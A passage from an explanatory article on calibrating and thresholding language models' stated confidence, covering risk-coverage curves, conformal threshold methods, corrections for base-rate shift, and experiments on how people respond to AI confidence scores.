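The threshold also has to suit the range of confidence levels the model states. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) put 12 factual questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model stated 100% confidence in 11 answers and 95% in the other, and the grader marked eight right. One of the four answers marked wrong correctly named three Nobel laureates but included a middle initial missing from the answer key. A system that sent answers with stated confidence below 80% to a person would have sent none of the 12. On a different set of questions, with a scale of 1 to 10, the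 same model's confidence tracked its accuracy moderately well.

### Selective acceptance

People often can't quantify the loss from a failure, but they can say what error rate they will tolerate. They can then accept only the results whose confidence is above a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system accepts and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises.

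With Model B, accepting every task gives 100% coverage and a 40% error rate, while accepting only the tasks rated 0.9 gives 50% coverage and a 10% error rate. Model C has the same curve because it ranks the tasks the same way. With Model A, a user can only accept every task or none, since accepting tasks at random would leave the error rate at 40% on average. Model D has the same AUROC as Model B but a different curve, because it gives 1.0 to 37.5% of its tasks and never fails on those. Someone who tolerates a 5% error rate can accept those tasks with Model D but none with Model B.

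A better confidence signal can greatly increase coverage, the share of answers accepted at a given error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared an average of token probabilities with the same model's check of its answer. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on science questions, using the check instead of the average reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. At a 10% error limit, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. The improvement was much smaller on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

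Models also state few distinct confidence levels, which limits the choice of threshold for acting on them. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. The median combination of model and question set had six distinct confidence levels, and 58% of the cases shared the most common one. A person with time to review 30% of the cases might find that one threshold sends them 10% and the next sends them 68%.

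Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations where Sun and colleagues tried it. Combining ten queries per case raised the median number of confidence levels to 228, but the risk–coverage curve improved in only 10 of the 25 combinations and got worse in 12, so finer control did not reliably reduce errors.

### Setting the threshold from past results

The obvious method is to find the lowest threshold at which the past error rate met the target. This tends to be too optimistic, since the search favors thresholds that were lucky. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, add a margin by requiring that

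failures accepted ≤ target error rate × number accepted − 1.

Model B's record has 5 failures among the 50 tasks rated 0.9. For a target error rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 4, so the threshold fails even though the past error rate was exactly 10%. For a target of 15%, the right-hand side is 6.5, so the threshold passes. If new cases come from the same population as the record, this method keeps the error rate among accepted cases within the target on average, but does not guarantee this for any one record.

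*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate to fall below the target. Five failures in 50 cases give a bound of about 18%. Meeting a 10% target takes at least 22 accepted cases, even with no failures.

Neither method makes an uninformative signal useful. When Badshah and colleagues had a small Qwen model judge which of two replies people preferred, its stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50, and about a quarter of its judgments were wrong. A threshold on that confidence could meet a 10% error target only by accepting almost none of the judgments. They got much better results from token probabilities averaged over both orders of the two replies.

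The assurance also no longer holds when the population changes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, with a target error rate of 10%. In 14 of 16 runs, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target, even though the method kept adjusting the threshold.

### When the tasks get harder

Suppose Model B's base rate of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the distribution of its confidence within each group, successes and failures, stays the same. Of 100 new tasks, 20 succeed and 80 fail. Model B gives 0.9 to 15 of the successes (75%) and 10 of the failures (12.5%). A report of 0.9 now means a 60% chance of success (15 of 25).

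Multiplying the new base-rate odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives the same answer, 3 to 2. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that even perfectly calibrated probabilities need this correction.

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, someone who took 0.9 literally would get 15 − 20 = −5. The corrected confidence of 60% is below the threshold, so the right decision is to accept nothing. Model B's report is therefore useless for this decision, although its AUROC is still 0.8125. The report would still be useful if the loss from a failure only equaled the gain from a success, since 15 − 10 = 5.

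A stated confidence justifies acceptance only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the threshold odds divided by the base-rate odds. A threshold of two thirds corresponds to odds of 2, so the ratio must exceed 1.33 at a base rate of 0.6 and 8 at a base rate of 0.2. For GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, 35% of which worked, the ratio would have to exceed 3.7, which is implausible for most ratings when the distributions for working and failing patches overlap almost completely.

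### Why the distributions may change too

The correction assumes that the model's confidence is distributed the same way on new failures as on old ones. Flores and colleagues argue that this kind of assumption is reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the same symptoms however common it is. It is less safe for AI tasks, because harder tasks may fail for subtler reasons, and the model may report as much confidence in those failures as in its successes. If the model reported 0.9 on half of the 80 failures instead of an eighth, a report of 0.9 would mean a 27% chance of success instead of 60%.

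The correction can also err in the other direction. Suppose the new set contains the same two kinds of task as before, but with 10 easier ones and 90 harder ones. Then 9 + 27 = 36 of the 100 tasks succeed. Model B still gives 0.9 to the easier tasks, and 90% of them succeed, so its numbers need no correction. Adjusting for the lower base rate would wrongly reduce 0.9 to 0.77.

The base rate alone can't show which kind of change has occurred. AUROC can help, because it stays the same if only the base rate changes. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that a different AUROC therefore rules out a change in the base rate alone. In the example with 10 easier tasks, AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.62. An unchanged AUROC is weaker evidence, since the distributions of confidence for successes and failures can change without affecting it.

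### Checking with new cases

To find out what has happened, someone has to check the outcomes of a random sample of the new tasks:

1. Choose the tasks without regard to their stated confidence. A sample of accepted tasks alone can't show how many good results the threshold rejects.
2. Compare the confidence distributions of successes and of failures with the old ones.
3. Calculate the success rate at each confidence level above the threshold.
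4. Keep the old numbers, adjust them for the new base rate or fit a new correction, depending on the results.

The number of tasks needed depends on how close the success rate is to the threshold. Twenty tasks rated 0.9 are usually enough to tell a 90% success rate from 60%, because the expected numbers of successes are 18 and 12. Showing that a 60% success rate is below a threshold of two thirds takes about 200 tasks. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates from fewer than 50 accepted cases.

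Stated confidences can reveal a change in the base rate before anyone checks outcomes. In the first example above, suppose the share of tasks that Model B rates 0.9 drops from 50% to 25%. If the two distributions are unchanged, the new base rate must be (0.25 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.2. This calculation fails for Model A because its two distributions are identical. Saeed and colleagues used a related test on models that choose from a fixed list of options. They tracked how often the models chose each option and detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Methods based on confidence had missed these changes.

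### How people respond to confidence scores

A person who sees a confidence score may not follow any threshold rule. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles.

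On eight puzzles, the confidence was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice (95% interval 18 to 23). On seven other puzzles, the confidence was high for wrong advice or low for right advice, and accuracy rose by only 2 points (0 to 4). When right advice came with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the right one.

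Fregosi and colleagues call the two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but they differ more in discrimination than in calibration. The labels identified every error in the first condition and were always reversed in the second. The experiment therefore shows that people respond strongly to confidence labels, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary overconfidence harms them. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, which could account for some of the gap between them.

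Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested numerical probabilities. They randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20 and gave every group ten visual pattern puzzles. One group worked without AI, and the other four saw an AI's answers, which were right for six of the ten puzzles. Of those four groups, one also saw a written explanation from a language model, one saw a heatmap of the important parts of the image, and one saw the AI's probability for every option.

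People who saw probabilities rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one in 30 of 80 opportunities (37.5%), compared with 13 of 80 (16.2%) for people who saw written explanations. The four groups did not differ significantly in this rate (p = 0.055) or in accuracy. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the format may not be the only cause of any difference.

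On verbal logic questions, with 80 other participants, the results favored explanations. The AI was again right on 60% of the questions.

| Information shown | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Accepting every answer from the AI would have given 60% accuracy. People who saw probabilities did worse than that on the logic questions and about the same on the visual puzzles (60.5%). By that standard, the probabilities had no value in either experiment. On the logic questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities gave people little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

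Cohen and colleagues also calculated that a fixed rule would have given 69.5% accuracy on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This suggests that the probabilities contained information people didn't fully use, but the researchers calculated the result afterwards from the same participants' answers, so the rule needs a new test.

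People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they see the outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge, 50 times each, whether an AI was right. Participants saw only the AI's stated confidence and got feedback after each judgment.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 judgments | Accuracy, last 10 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
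| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people in that group never learned to use it. The confidence distributions for right and wrong answers barely overlapped (AUROC above 0.99), which made the task easier. People would probably learn more slowly with real models, whose distributions overlap more.

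A few bad experiences can also make people ignore good information. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI's answers were right. One group saw five confidently wrong answers early in a series of 60. The confidence scores were then as informative as before, but this group bet about 5 cents at a time, compared with 7 cents in a group that had not seen the errors. They were also worse at judging whether the AI was right (78% correct, against 89%) and earned less per question.
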